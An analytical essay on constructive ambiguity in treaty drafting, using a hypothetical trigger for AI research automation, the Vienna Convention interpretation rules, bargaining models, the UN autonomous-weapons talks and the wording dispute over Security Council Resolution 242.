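# Constructive ambiguity in treaty texts and qualitative triggers for AI research automation

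## What a treaty trigger is and how its wording can be left open

International agreements often contain duties that begin only when something happens, such as an armed attack, an epidemic, or a stock of weapons growing past a fixed number. A trigger is a condition, written into an agreement, that activates an obligation or a right. If the condition is a number, both sides can at least in principle count. A trigger is qualitative when it instead depends on a word of judgement, such as "substantial" or "significant", and two parties can accept it while expecting it to take effect at quite different times. Diplomats sometimes leave wording open in this way deliberately, so that parties who disagree can accept the same text, a practice usually called constructive ambiguity.

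Suppose two rival states, each home to companies that build advanced AI, want certain duties, such as inspections or a pause on the largest training runs, to start once AI systems do much of the work of AI research. One delegation thinks this point arrives when AI systems write most of the code in a laboratory. The other thinks people are still doing the research as long as they choose the experiments, which would put the point years later. Neither will sign the other's definition, but they could both sign a text that says "substantial automation of AI research" rather than have no agreement. If they do, it is hard to know whether they have a working agreement or have each privately understood the phrase in their own way.

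Automation of AI research means that AI systems design, train and test new AI systems. The argument for attaching treaty duties to it is that it would give governments an earlier signal than the appearance of a dangerous capability. Each generation of AI systems can help build the next, so the gap between generations may shrink, and a government that waited for a dangerous capability before acting might have months to respond when it had expected years. How much earlier the signal would come depends on how strong this feedback is, which is open to dispute because faster researchers do not by themselves supply more computing power for experiments. If computing power is the real limit, a heavily automated laboratory might advance only a little faster than before, and the trigger would impose its duties too soon. If the feedback is strong, a trigger that takes effect late would be almost useless.

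No international agreement in force appears to contain a trigger of this sort, so any lessons about one have to come from older texts on other subjects and from the general law of treaties.

### Condition, decider, consequence

An invented treaty clause might read, "If the Joint Commission finds that a party has substantially automated AI research, that party shall admit inspectors within thirty days." It has three parts. The condition is substantial automation of AI research. The decider, the person, body or state with the power to say whether the condition holds, is the Joint Commission. The consequence is the duty to admit inspectors within thirty days.

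Drafters can make each part exact or leave it open separately, but they can easily spend all their effort on the adjective. If they change "the Joint Commission finds" to "a party finds", the clause commits each state to report on itself when it thinks fit. If they name no decider, each party will apply its own interpretation of the open term, with no procedure for resolving disagreements.

A treaty can also name who decides and still leave the matter unsettled. The peace treaties that the Allies made with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania after the Second World War sent disputes to a commission of three: one member from each side, and a third whom the United Nations Secretary-General could appoint if the sides failed to agree on one. In 1950 the International Court of Justice advised that a government had a duty to name its member. But the Court also found that if the government refused, the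 Secretary-General could not fill the empty seat, because the treaties gave him power over the third seat only. A party could therefore prevent the commission from forming by breaking its duty to name a member.

### Five ways to leave a text open

"Ambiguity" is often a loose label for any unclear wording. At least five different things can lie behind it:

- Ambiguity in the strict sense, where the words have two or more distinct meanings. "Each party shall report its AI research" could refer to research about AI, or to research on any subject that AI systems carry out.
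- Vagueness, where a term has clear cases and borderline cases with no sharp line between them. If duties begin when AI does "a substantial part" of a laboratory's research, ninety-five per cent counts and one per cent does not, but thirty is anyone's guess.
- Generality. "Any automated tool used in developing AI" is fairly clear, only very wide: it takes in a spelling checker as well as a system that runs experiments overnight.
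- Silence: "Duties begin when a government laboratory has automated its research", with nothing about private companies.
- Discretion, which hands the judgement to a party, as in "when a party considers that its laboratories have automated AI research".

Lawyers most often confuse the first two, ambiguity and vagueness. Papić (2021), in *In Defense of Uncertainty*, an article on unclear rules in international law, says roughly that a rule is ambiguous if it has multiple meanings and vague if there is no pre-established answer to the issue it regulates. A rule can be both, and "substantial automation of AI research" is a good candidate. "Substantial" is vague, and the phrase is also ambiguous because the share of research that AI systems do could be a share of tasks or a share of working hours, which can differ widely. The difference between ambiguity and vagueness matters to a negotiator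 who wants to clarify the text later, because choosing one meaning resolves an ambiguity, while vagueness requires somebody to draw a line or judge case by case.

Silence in a treaty deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because each side tends to assume that the gap favours it. *Political life of treaties* (Orakhelashvili, 2021) describes an example from the Chinese civil war. In notes exchanged with their treaty of August 1945, the Soviet Union promised China's Nationalist government that all Soviet aid would go to it, and so none to its Communist rivals. The Soviet Union did not promise to keep the Communists out of Manchuria, where Soviet forces were taking the Japanese surrender. In 1946 the Communists moved into the region in large numbers and armed themselves from Japanese stocks. Whether Soviet troops handed weapons over is disputed, and would be a separate matter from the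 movement itself. Even the US State Department thought that nothing in the treaty obliged the Soviet Union to keep the Communists out. The Nationalists had made large concessions for a treaty that lacked the protection they needed most.

### Constructive ambiguity, and rules against standards

An open text is a case of constructive ambiguity if its drafters left it open on purpose, whichever of the five devices they used. Byers (2021), in *Still agreeing to disagree*, says the term is generally credited to Henry Kissinger, the former US Secretary of State. Byers studied United Nations Security Council resolutions on the use of force, among them Resolution 1441 on Iraq and Resolution 1973 on Libya, and found deliberate redundancies, contradictions and imprecisions. He rejects the view of some scholars that these are a "design weakness". Papić likewise holds that unclear rules usually come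 from deliberate choice and seldom from poor drafting, and that broad language sometimes makes agreement possible by postponing the dispute. But she thinks international law should be clear where it can be, and that open wording is justified where differing interests or a complex subject prevent this.

The postponement may benefit one side more than the other. The philosophy blog post *Against clarity again with some Stebbing*, which discusses a defence of constructive ambiguity by the scholar Pehar, accepts the practice as one of a diplomat's tools but notes that a stronger or better-informed side may exploit it. For AI research, better information may be the more important advantage, because the state that hosts a laboratory can see much more of what happens inside it than the other state can.

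Domestic lawyers know a version of this drafting choice as the choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, because the legislature has decided in advance how fast is too fast. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, which leaves much of that decision to a police officer or judge, who considers the weather and traffic afterwards. Rules are easy to apply and predict, but they catch some harmless conduct and miss some that is harmful, and a person who knows the exact limit can stop just short of it. Standards are harder to sidestep, but their application has to be argued each time. International law has many standards; Papić's examples include the "fair and equitable" treatment that many investment treaties promise to foreign investors.

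A trigger set at four fifths of a laboratory's code would be a rule, while "substantial automation" is a standard. Treaties differ from traffic law in that a judge can settle a disagreement between a motorist and a police officer, but two states may have nobody to settle theirs unless they have agreed on somebody.

The legal scholar Thomas Franck argued that precision helps compliance, because a vague norm makes it easier to justify breaking it. The argument is plausible, but the evidence is hard to interpret because, as Papić points out, states may comply with clear rules for reasons other than their clarity. For example, states keep the clear rule that protects foreign embassies, but every state that does so also has embassies of its own that need protection.

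### How international law reads disputed words

Rules of treaty interpretation limit what a party can later claim an open term means. Three articles of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, set out these rules. Orakhelashvili notes that they were customary law (law that binds states through their general practice, without a treaty) before the Convention existed. That matters for any agreement with the United States, which signed the Convention but never ratified it.

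The general rule in Article 31 is that an interpreter reads a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. In the phrase "substantial automation of AI research", the ordinary meaning of "substantial" rules out the extremes. A party could not credibly argue that automating one task is enough, or that every human researcher must first be replaced. Context includes the preamble and annexes, so an annex with worked examples would narrow the term considerably. If the preamble described the treaty's purpose as giving governments time to respond, that would favour an earlier trigger over a later one.

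Context also includes any agreement that all the parties made in connection with the treaty, and any instrument that one or more of them made and the others accepted as related to it. The acceptance requirement matters because states often issue interpretive statements, which are declarations of what they take a text to mean. If a state announces on the day of signature that "substantial" means half of all working hours, and the other side ignores or rejects that statement, it does not become part of the context.

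The parties can also settle the meaning after they sign. Article 31 requires an interpreter to consider any later agreement between them on interpretation, and later practice in applying the treaty if it "establishes the agreement of the parties". One state's practice is not enough, but if both states treated a particular laboratory as having met the trigger and acted on that, their conduct would count for much more. The article also gives a term a special meaning if the parties intended one.

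Article 32 lets an interpreter use supplementary material, including the drafting history and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty, to confirm the result under Article 31. The interpreter can use this material to determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. Constructively ambiguous text meets this condition, so the interpreter can turn to the drafts, but they are likely to show that the two delegations never agreed on a meaning.

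Differences between language versions can also leave a treaty's wording open. Under Article 33, each authentic version has equal authority unless the parties have agreed that one prevails, and interpreters presume that the terms mean the same in each. If the versions differ in a way that the earlier articles do not resolve, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles them, given the treaty's object and purpose. Martino, in *Determining Indeterminacy*, thinks these presumptions provide "a mere veneer of certainty". In a treaty between the United States and China, a translator could render "substantial" with a Chinese word closer to "in large quantity" or one closer to "in substance", and a laboratory might satisfy one meaning and not the other.

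This method can favour one side fairly clearly even when the words are loose. The Yalta Agreement of February 1945 provided that Poland's existing provisional government, which was loyal to Moscow, should be "reorganized on a broader democratic basis" with leaders from Poland and abroad. Harry Truman, who became US president soon afterwards, demanded a new provisional government. The Soviet Union insisted that the existing one remain the core. According to Orakhelashvili, the US Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly conceded in private that the Soviet legal position was correct. The wording supports that position, because reorganising a body ordinarily means changing it rather than replacing it. The text left open how many outsiders had to join and on what terms, but it did not call for a new government.

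The three articles contain no instruction to leave a question open because the drafters wanted it open. International lawyers like to call a treaty a "disagreement reduced to writing", a phrase Klabbers (2025) used as the title of his Hague Academy course. A court with jurisdiction over the disagreement will still decide it. States that want the ambiguity to last therefore have a reason to deny courts jurisdiction over the treaty, which also removes the most obvious body to decide disputes about it.

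Security Council resolutions are not treaties, but they contain much of the best-known open wording, including the missing definite article in Resolution 242 of 1967 on the Arab-Israeli conflict. The International Court of Justice's *Unilateral Declaration of Independence (Advisory Opinion)* (2010), on Kosovo, gives the standard account of how to interpret them. The Court said that the Vienna rules on treaty interpretation "may provide guidance", but a single body votes on a resolution, which can bind states that had no part in drafting it. The Court may therefore also need to consider what Council members said when they adopted the text, other resolutions on the same issue, and the later practice of United Nations organs and affected states.

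In the Kosovo case, the International Court of Justice applied this test to an omission in Security Council Resolution 1244 of 1999. The resolution set up an interim administration for Kosovo but laid down no conditions for the territory's final status. The Court compared it with a resolution on Cyprus, adopted nineteen days later, that did specify what a settlement must contain. The Council evidently knew how to impose such conditions when it wanted to. Partly on that ground, the Court concluded that Resolution 1244 did not bar Kosovo's declaration of independence.

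## Why rival states sign words they read differently

Delegations that leave a term open usually know exactly what they disagree about. In the AI example, one delegation wants an early trigger and the other a late one. They could keep arguing, but neither would get inspections while they did, and the laboratories would keep working. This delay is usually worse for the state that expects to fall behind, which weakens its bargaining position.

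Suppose one government wants an early trigger, the other wants a late one, and someone proposes "substantial automation". The first government can tell its legislature that the duties will apply soon, the second can tell its companies that they are years away, and the text supports both readings well enough. The dispute returns when a laboratory has automated enough to meet the first government's reading but not the second's. The governments may even have swapped sides by then, because the one that wanted an early trigger may find that its own laboratory is the first to meet it.

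### A worked illustration

The numbers here are an illustration and come from no real negotiation. Suppose that, compared with having no agreement, each state gains 4 if its own reading later prevails and loses 3 if the rival's does. If p is the chance that its own reading prevails, signing is worth

4p − 3(1 − p) = 7p − 3.

The state signs if its expected gain is above zero, which requires the probability p that its reading wins to be above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. At even odds each state expects to gain 0.5, so both can sign without being naive. Their combined gain is 1 whichever reading wins, so the later dispute affects only how that gain is divided.

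With the stakes reversed, each state gains 3 if its reading prevails and loses 4 if it does not. Signing is then worth 7p − 4, where p is the state's estimate of its chance of prevailing, so each state needs a p above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Two estimates that high cannot both be accurate, because only one reading can prevail and accurate estimates would add up to 1. Both states therefore sign only if at least one is overconfident, and together they lose 1 whichever reading prevails. Vague wording may well encourage overconfidence, because each delegation's lawyers can build a respectable case for their own reading.

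Two further costs change the result. The later dispute may itself be expensive, and so may going without an agreement.

| Case | Each state signs if p is above | Gain over no agreement at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 4, lose 3 | 3/7 | 0.5 |
| Gain 4, lose 3, and the later dispute costs each side 0.5 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Gain 3, lose 4 | 4/7 | −0.5 |
| Gain 3, lose 4, and having no agreement costs each side 1 | 3/7 | 0.5 |

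A fairly small loss from a dispute eliminates the surplus in the favourable case. In the last row, delay is harmful enough that both states reasonably accept a bet they would otherwise refuse.

Even the favourable case does not explain why the states chose vague words. If they had settled on a fixed compromise worth 0.5 to each, such as half of all research hours, they would have had the same expected gain without the gamble or a later quarrel. So something else must have kept them from writing that compromise, agreeing on it, or defending it at home.

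### Why not fix a number?

One possible reason is that detailed terms take a lot of work to write. Battigalli and Maggi (2002), in *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts*, model a contract in which it is costly to describe the world and the parties' behaviour. They find that the best contract may be incomplete in two ways. It may leave discretion by not specifying behaviour in enough detail, as an AI treaty would if it required "appropriate precautions". It may also be rigid, with obligations that do not vary enough with circumstances, as they would not if a treaty sent inspectors every January whatever the laboratories were doing. A trigger such as "substantial automation" reduces rigidity without requiring drafters to list every research task and say how much of it AI systems must do. Horn, Maggi and Staiger (2010), in *Trade Agreements as Endogenously Incomplete Contracts*,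 take the same approach to trade and argue that contracting costs help explain several features of real trade agreements.

Rival states also agree to ambiguous wording because the future is hard to predict. Drafters who set the trigger at a certain share of code written by AI might find two years later that writing code was no longer the hard part of the research.

These arguments work best where the thing is hard to describe. They explain much less where each delegation knows which number it wants but cannot get the other to accept it. A threshold such as "half of all research hours" is easy to state. The counting rules behind it might take fifty pages, which is substantial work, but two close allies would have to do that work too.

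*Satisficing Contracts*, by Bolton and Faure-Grimaud, models the burden of negotiating as the time people spend thinking. The parties may leave some future transactions unspecified and name the party with the right to decide them. That party can then do its thinking later, so it has less reason to prolong the first negotiation. But the paper also finds that parties tend to resolve conflicts at the outset by writing more complete contracts, whereas diplomats who use constructive ambiguity leave conflicts unresolved. The time saved in the model also depends on naming somebody to decide, which rival states are often unwilling to do.

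### Hard bargaining, deadlines and audiences at home

A compromise number may also be hard to reach because both sides expect it to last. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models cooperation in two stages, in which states first bargain over the terms and then enforce them against the temptation to cheat. Earlier theorists had stressed that enforcement is easier between states that expect to deal with each other for a long time, since each can retaliate later. Fearon shows that this expectation can also make bargaining harder, because a small advantage in the terms brings benefits every year the agreement lasts and so may be worth holding out for.

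In the model, each side gives way at a yearly rate equal to the discount rate (how much less leaders value a benefit for each year they wait for it) times the annual loss from holding out, divided by the annual advantage of the better terms. Suppose the better terms are worth 1 a year, the worse terms are worth 0, and having no agreement means a loss of 5 a year. If leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year, each side's rate is 0.1 × 5 / 1 = 0.5. The two rates add up to 1, so the chance of agreement within a year is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63 per cent. This is Fearon's own example, and it describes the most wasteful equilibrium, so other equilibria bring agreement sooner. If leaders discount by only 5 per cent, the chance falls to about 39 per cent.

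Fearon does not discuss open wording, but the formula suggests how it might affect negotiations. If a loose phrase brings the better and worse terms closer together, to 0.75 and 0.25, the chance of agreement within a year rises to about 88 per cent. The states still care about the disputed point and have only postponed the dispute. Signing early is useful if the treaty delivers something in the meantime, such as regular reports or a hotline, but it gains them very little if every duty waits for the trigger.

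The evidence for the model is suggestive, and Fearon acknowledges that he has no systematic test. He draws on trade rounds and on the US-Soviet SALT talks of the early 1970s, where disagreement over who would back down delayed agreement more than fear of cheating did. He also warns that negotiations are a biased sample, because states may never seriously bargain over deals they expect to be unenforceable.

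States can also get past a deadlock by leaving out the disputed issue instead of wording it loosely. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for six years about a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, mainly over how many on-site inspections the Soviets would allow and how inspectors would conduct them. In 1963 the two governments left out underground tests and agreed to an exactly worded ban on the tests that each could detect without inspectors.

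Deadlines favour terms that delegations can agree on in time. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the key concessions came in May 1967, just before the negotiating authority Congress had given the US government ran out. Fearon reports that deadlines set by the negotiators themselves had been largely useless, and two rounds later, in the Uruguay Round, even the dates set by Congress passed without a deal. When a deadline is real, a vague phrase is attractive because two delegations can agree on an adjective in an evening, while they might need months to agree on how to count research hours.

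Audiences at home make vague terms more attractive. If a government wanted a trigger at 30 per cent and accepted 60, its opponents can see how much it gave away. A vague term hides the concession, or at least postpones it. But the rival also hears what the government tells its public. After a minister has assured parliament that the duties are years away, admitting that a laboratory has already met the trigger would be humiliating, and the loss from the later dispute could easily exceed the 0.5 in the illustration. Whether governments comply with duties they have described so differently at home is a separate, empirical question.

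States can also agree on a rule without agreeing on the reason for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such bargains incompletely theorized agreements. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) describes two kinds. People may accept an abstract formulation, such as freedom of speech, while disagreeing about much else, or they may accept a particular practice without sharing a theory that justifies it. Agreement on the phrase "substantial automation" is of the abstract kind.

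But in the earlier and better-known account, Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), people who disagree on an abstraction move to something more specific. One state might want inspections because it fears losing control of AI systems, and the other because it fears its rival's lead. They could still agree that inspectors will visit certain named sites twice a year. The treaty would specify this duty exactly and omit only the reason for it. Sunstein's argument therefore supports a treaty that is silent about its rationale more than one with a vague trigger. However, a later interpreter who must consider the silent treaty's object and purpose will have less evidence of them.

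### Definition first: the talks on autonomous weapons

Negotiators can instead refuse to discuss duties until they have settled what the words mean. Some states have done this in talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal.

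The parties first took up the subject in 2013, and experts met in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In December 2021 the treaty's Sixth Review Conference ended without progress. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries had blocked movement towards binding rules. Two years later the parties told a group of governmental experts to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". That phrase was itself constructively ambiguous, because supporters of a treaty could read the work as a first draft of one and opponents could read it as voluntary guidance.

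The group met formally for 30 days over three years, and much of the argument was about definitions. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes technical debates over how to characterise the weapons and what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" means. The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), characterised such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. WILPF, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, recorded that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during the March 2026 session. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted 66 parties to the Convention among them.

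By the last day, in September 2026, the definition had become quite exact. According to an automatic transcript on a United Nations website, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the group understood it to depend on what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose or primary function. The group had considered and declined proposals framed in those terms. He also distinguished two situations that the wording might have blurred. Military personnel who pick out a particular formation to attack have determined the targets themselves, but giving the system a class of targets and letting it determine which objects to engage does not take it outside the definition.

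Yet the chair called this clearer definition only a "working characterization", and Turkey's delegate noted that the text left future understandings open. In an interpretive statement, Turkey said it was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and that the word "must" reflected only duties a state already had. Turkey also read the references to human control as not requiring constant direct control over a weapon.

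The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced far-reaching changes at the last minute, and asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Russia's delegate welcomed the report but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.

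The Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument but failed to get consensus, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The compromise gives the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, as saying that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the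 month before.

Thirteen years after they took up the subject, the parties have a working definition and no new rules. Work on the definition surely took time, but Russia objected to new restrictions as such, and its delegate repeated the objection after the group had agreed on the definition. A government that does not want the duties can ask for a definition as a respectable way to delay, and a good definition will not change its mind. Looser wording would have met the same opposition under the same consensus rule. The open phrase about the instrument's nature did help keep every party in the talks, but they still have to settle whether the rules will bind anyone.

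Fearon points out that such a deadlock can break when many states are bargaining, because the others may make their own deal and exclude a state that holds out, which gives it a reason to settle. The threat of exclusion is weak against states that are essential to the agreement, as the United States and Russia arguably are for autonomous weapons. Two rival AI powers cannot threaten each other this way, because neither can make the agreement without the other.

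## Leaving a word out: Security Council Resolution 242

In the Six-Day War of June 1967, Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula and the Gaza Strip from Egypt, the West Bank and East Jerusalem from Jordan, and the Golan Heights from Syria. On 22 November the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 242, whose principles for peace included "withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The clause has no "the" or "all" before "territories", and diplomats and lawyers have argued ever since about whether it requires Israel to withdraw from all the territory it captured.

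### How the words came out

Clearer texts were proposed, but their sponsors could not get them adopted. Lynk, in *Conceived in Law* (2007), describes two drafts calling for full withdrawal that won simple majorities in the General Assembly in July but fell short of the required two thirds. Later that month Arthur Goldberg, the US ambassador to the United Nations, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, agreed on a text that would have required Israel to withdraw to its lines of 4 June. Arab diplomats rejected it because it made them acknowledge Israel's right to exist in peace but did nothing for the rights of Palestinian refugees. Abba Eban, Israel's foreign minister, was equally opposed and later recalled "a terrifying moment" when Goldberg presented it to him.

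By November the argument had moved to the Security Council, where members weighed several drafts.

| Draft | Withdrawal wording | Rejects taking territory by war |
|---|---|---|
| Latin American, first put to the General Assembly in July | From "all the territories" | Yes |
| India, Mali and Nigeria, 7 November | From "all the territories" | Yes |
| United States, 7 November | "From occupied territories" | No |
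| United Kingdom, 16 November | "From territories occupied in the recent conflict" | Yes, in the preamble |
| Soviet Union, 20 November | To positions held before 5 June | Yes |

Lord Caradon, the British ambassador, started from the American wording, which Eban had vetted. To reassure the Arab governments, he added the words "in the recent conflict" and a preamble that stressed "the inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war". McHugo, in *Resolution 242* (2002), found in British archives that Eban fought both additions. In one note Eban complained that "in the recent conflict" made the principle "a mathematically precise formula for restoring the June 4 Map", and said Israel would never restore it. The American, Canadian and Danish delegates together asked Caradon to delete both phrases, but he kept them. According to the memoirs of Gideon Rafael, then Israel's ambassador to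 the United Nations, Caradon also tried to put "the" before "territories" but backed down when the Americans and Israelis objected.

The Soviet Union tried to remove the ambiguity. Israeli sources say that the Soviet prime minister asked President Johnson to accept the word "all" and that Johnson refused. On 20 November Vasily Kuznetsov, the deputy foreign minister, introduced the Soviet draft. Caradon's reply is recorded in the UN Security Council's *1381st Meeting* (1967). He said both sides had pressed him to change the withdrawal provisions and he would not, because the whole structure would collapse if members started pulling out bricks. He also warned against "over-definition in advance". He said the Council should state principles and send a special representative to work out with the parties how to apply them.

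Caradon's speech is a good defence of constructive ambiguity, except that he also insisted the wording was "perfectly plain".

Two days later the Indian delegate, Gopalaswami Parthasarathi, told the Council that he understood the British draft to require withdrawal from "all the territories". On that understanding, India, Mali and Nigeria did not press their own draft to a vote. Caradon warmly welcomed their decision but neither accepted nor rejected that reading, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *1382nd Meeting* (1967). He said that every delegation had its own interpretation and that only the resolution would bind them. All fifteen members then voted for it, and Kuznetsov did not insist on a vote for his own draft.

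### One article in two languages

"The territories occupied in the recent conflict" would have meant all of them. A bare plural, without "the", is less definite because it can refer to all of a group or only part of it. McHugo gives the example of a park notice, "Dogs must be kept on the lead near ponds in the park", which covers every dog and every pond. But if a newspaper reports that a storm damaged houses near the harbour, readers don't assume that it damaged all of them. Bare plurals tend to cover every case in rules, but not in reports of events. The withdrawal clause is closer to a rule, which supports McHugo's reading, but it also concerns one particular withdrawal. He has a better example in the resolution itself, which affirms the need to guarantee free navigation "through international waterways in the area". That phrase has no "all" either, and it would be odd to read it as only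 some of them.

The French text has "des territoires occupés". Here "des" is a contraction of "de" and "les", so the phrase means "from the occupied territories". "De territoires" would have left the extent of the withdrawal as open as the English does. Armand Bérard, the French delegate, said after the vote that the French text was equally authentic and left no room for ambiguity. Eban told the Council the same afternoon that he was sending his government only the original English text.

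In *Understanding UN Security Council Resolution 242*, the Israeli diplomat and lawyer Meir Rosenne calls the French a mistranslation and says that the language of the original draft should prevail. Lynk instead applies, by analogy, the Vienna Convention's rule for treaties in several languages and looks for a meaning that fits both versions. This favours full withdrawal, since the English can be read that way and the French cannot easily be read as requiring less. But the analogy is a little strained, because negotiators had fought over the English word by word, and it would be strange if a translator had settled a question they could not agree on.

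### The case for partial withdrawal

Council members saw the phrase "all the territories" but voted for a text without it. Eban told them that negotiators had discussed the missing words at length and deliberately left them out to avoid prejudicing any party's negotiating position. Two years later the British foreign secretary, Michael Stewart, confirmed to Parliament that the omission of "all" was deliberate.

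The resolution also gives every state in the area a right to live "within secure and recognized boundaries". Goldberg had told the Council a week before the vote that neither the 1949 armistice lines nor the 1967 ceasefire lines were secure and recognized, and that the parties themselves would have to work the boundaries out. They would have had little left to work out if Israel simply had to return to the lines of 4 June. In 1973 Goldberg wrote that the text was ambiguous but "tilts" towards adjustments that would give Israel secure boundaries, without endorsing a complete redrawing of the map.

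The preamble is the main obstacle to this reading. Rosenne replies that a preamble creates no legal obligation, and that the ban on acquiring territory by war does not apply to a state that captured land while defending itself. He cites the jurists Elihu Lauterpacht and Stephen Schwebel for the distinction between aggressors and defenders.

Some other evidence for partial withdrawal is weaker than its advocates suggest. Rosenne writes that the Council rejected the Soviet wording, but the Council never voted on that wording. He also quotes Kuznetsov as admitting, after the resolution was adopted, that it left Israel much leeway to set new boundaries. But on the day of the vote, Kuznetsov told the Council that he understood the decision to mean withdrawal from "all, and we repeat, all" the Arab territories seized.

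Both sides quote Caradon and George Brown, the British foreign secretary in 1967. Rosenne says Caradon repeatedly said that nobody had intended to demand a return to the 1967 lines. Caradon wrote in 1981 that he had been prepared to accept small, mutually beneficial changes at places such as Latrun and Tulkarm, but that conquest could not justify annexation. These positions are compatible, because Caradon could think the old armistice line was badly drawn and still oppose letting Israel keep the land it had conquered beyond it. Brown told the General Assembly in September 1967 that no state should be allowed "to extend its frontiers as a result of a war". In 1970, after he had left office, the Jerusalem Post quoted him as saying that the missing article meant Israel would not withdraw from all the territories. His statement before the vote is better evidence of what Council members thought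 they were adopting.

### The case for full withdrawal

Lynk and McHugo argue from the preamble that if no state may acquire territory by war, Israel cannot keep part of what it captured just because the withdrawal clause omits "the". Both maintain that modern international law makes no exception for wars of self-defence, so it does not matter who started the war. Lynk adds that if the Council had meant to revive the old right of conquest, it would have had to do so explicitly.

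They also rely on what the delegates said. By McHugo's count, ten of the fifteen members took the resolution to require withdrawal from all the territories, six expressly (India, Mali, Nigeria, Bulgaria, the Soviet Union and France) and four by implication (Britain, Ethiopia, Argentina and Brazil). Lynk counts the same ten. The International Court of Justice treats members' statements as a guide to what a resolution means, so the count is useful evidence.

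The evidence is solid for the six but weaker for the other four. The Argentine delegate said he would have preferred "a clearer text", such as the Latin American one with "all the territories", which suggests that he noticed the gap and voted for the draft anyway. Brazil's delegate restated the general rule against conquest and added that states could still correct their borders by free agreement. Near the end of the meeting, Goldberg said he had voted for the draft "and not for each and every speech that has been made". This makes it hard to treat the silence of the remaining five members as agreement, though none of them said that Israel could keep any of the land.

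McHugo also argues from good faith that an interpreter should prefer a clear meaning if one is available, and that the Council could hardly have wanted an unclear text. His argument is historically doubtful, because Caradon spent a week declining to make the text clearer.

Under both readings, a border might move if both neighbours agreed. Parthasarathi, the firmest advocate of "all the territories", said that mutual adjustments were not ruled out, and Goldberg had said that no state could fix secure boundaries by force or by acting alone. The readings differ over what Israel must return before there is an agreement. If full withdrawal is the rule, Israel is holding land that it must return, though its neighbours may choose to trade some of it. If the extent of withdrawal is still open, Israel doesn't have to return any particular piece of land until negotiators have drawn a line, and it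 can ask for something in exchange for each piece.

The reading that requires full withdrawal is probably the stronger legal interpretation on who may take title to the land, because nothing in the resolution gives Israel any of it without consent. But advocates of partial withdrawal are right that the Council did not make the line of 4 June 1967 the final border.

### What the parties did with the text

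The Council also set no date for withdrawal and no order of steps, which may have been a more serious gap than the missing "the". Syria's delegate complained before the vote that the lack of any time limit or method almost nullified the reference to withdrawal. After the vote, Egypt's foreign minister told the Council that full withdrawal had to come first. Eban said that Israel would maintain the ceasefire lines until peace treaties replaced them. Adding "all the" would not have settled whether withdrawal or peace treaties came first.

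That problem fell to Gunnar Jarring, the Swedish diplomat whom the UN Secretary-General appointed as special representative. His mandate was to "promote agreement and assist efforts", and he had no power to decide what the resolution meant. Syria rejected the resolution and would not deal with him. Egypt wanted Israel to commit to withdrawal, and Israel wanted direct negotiations. In February 1971 Jarring asked both for parallel commitments. Egypt said it was ready for a peace agreement if Israel would withdraw from Sinai and Gaza. Israel answered that it would not return to the lines it had held before 5 June 1967, and the mission never recovered.

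After the war of October 1973, the Council called on the parties to implement Resolution 242, in language that lawyers generally consider binding, and Syria accepted it. In their 1979 peace treaty, Egypt and Israel replaced the open clause with an exact one. Israel promised to withdraw all its armed forces and civilians from Sinai, behind the international boundary between Egypt and the former British mandate of Palestine. It finished withdrawing in 1982, except where the two countries disputed the position of boundary markers, chiefly at the Red Sea resort of Taba. The treaty provided for conciliation or arbitration of such disputes. A tribunal ruled for Egypt on Taba in 1988, and Israel handed over the resort in 1989. The Taba dispute was much smaller than the one over "territories", but it shows that a treaty can help settle a disagreement by providing for someone to decide it.

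Israel and Jordan made peace in 1994 and based their border on the old mandate boundary. The treaty did not settle the status of the West Bank, which Israel had captured in 1967 and Jordan had since stopped claiming. The Oslo accords of the 1990s between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization also cited Resolution 242, but no final agreement followed. Israel extended its law to the Golan Heights in 1981, and the Security Council declared this void. Lynk notes that Sinai was the only one of the five territories captured in 1967 to be returned in full under the resolution.

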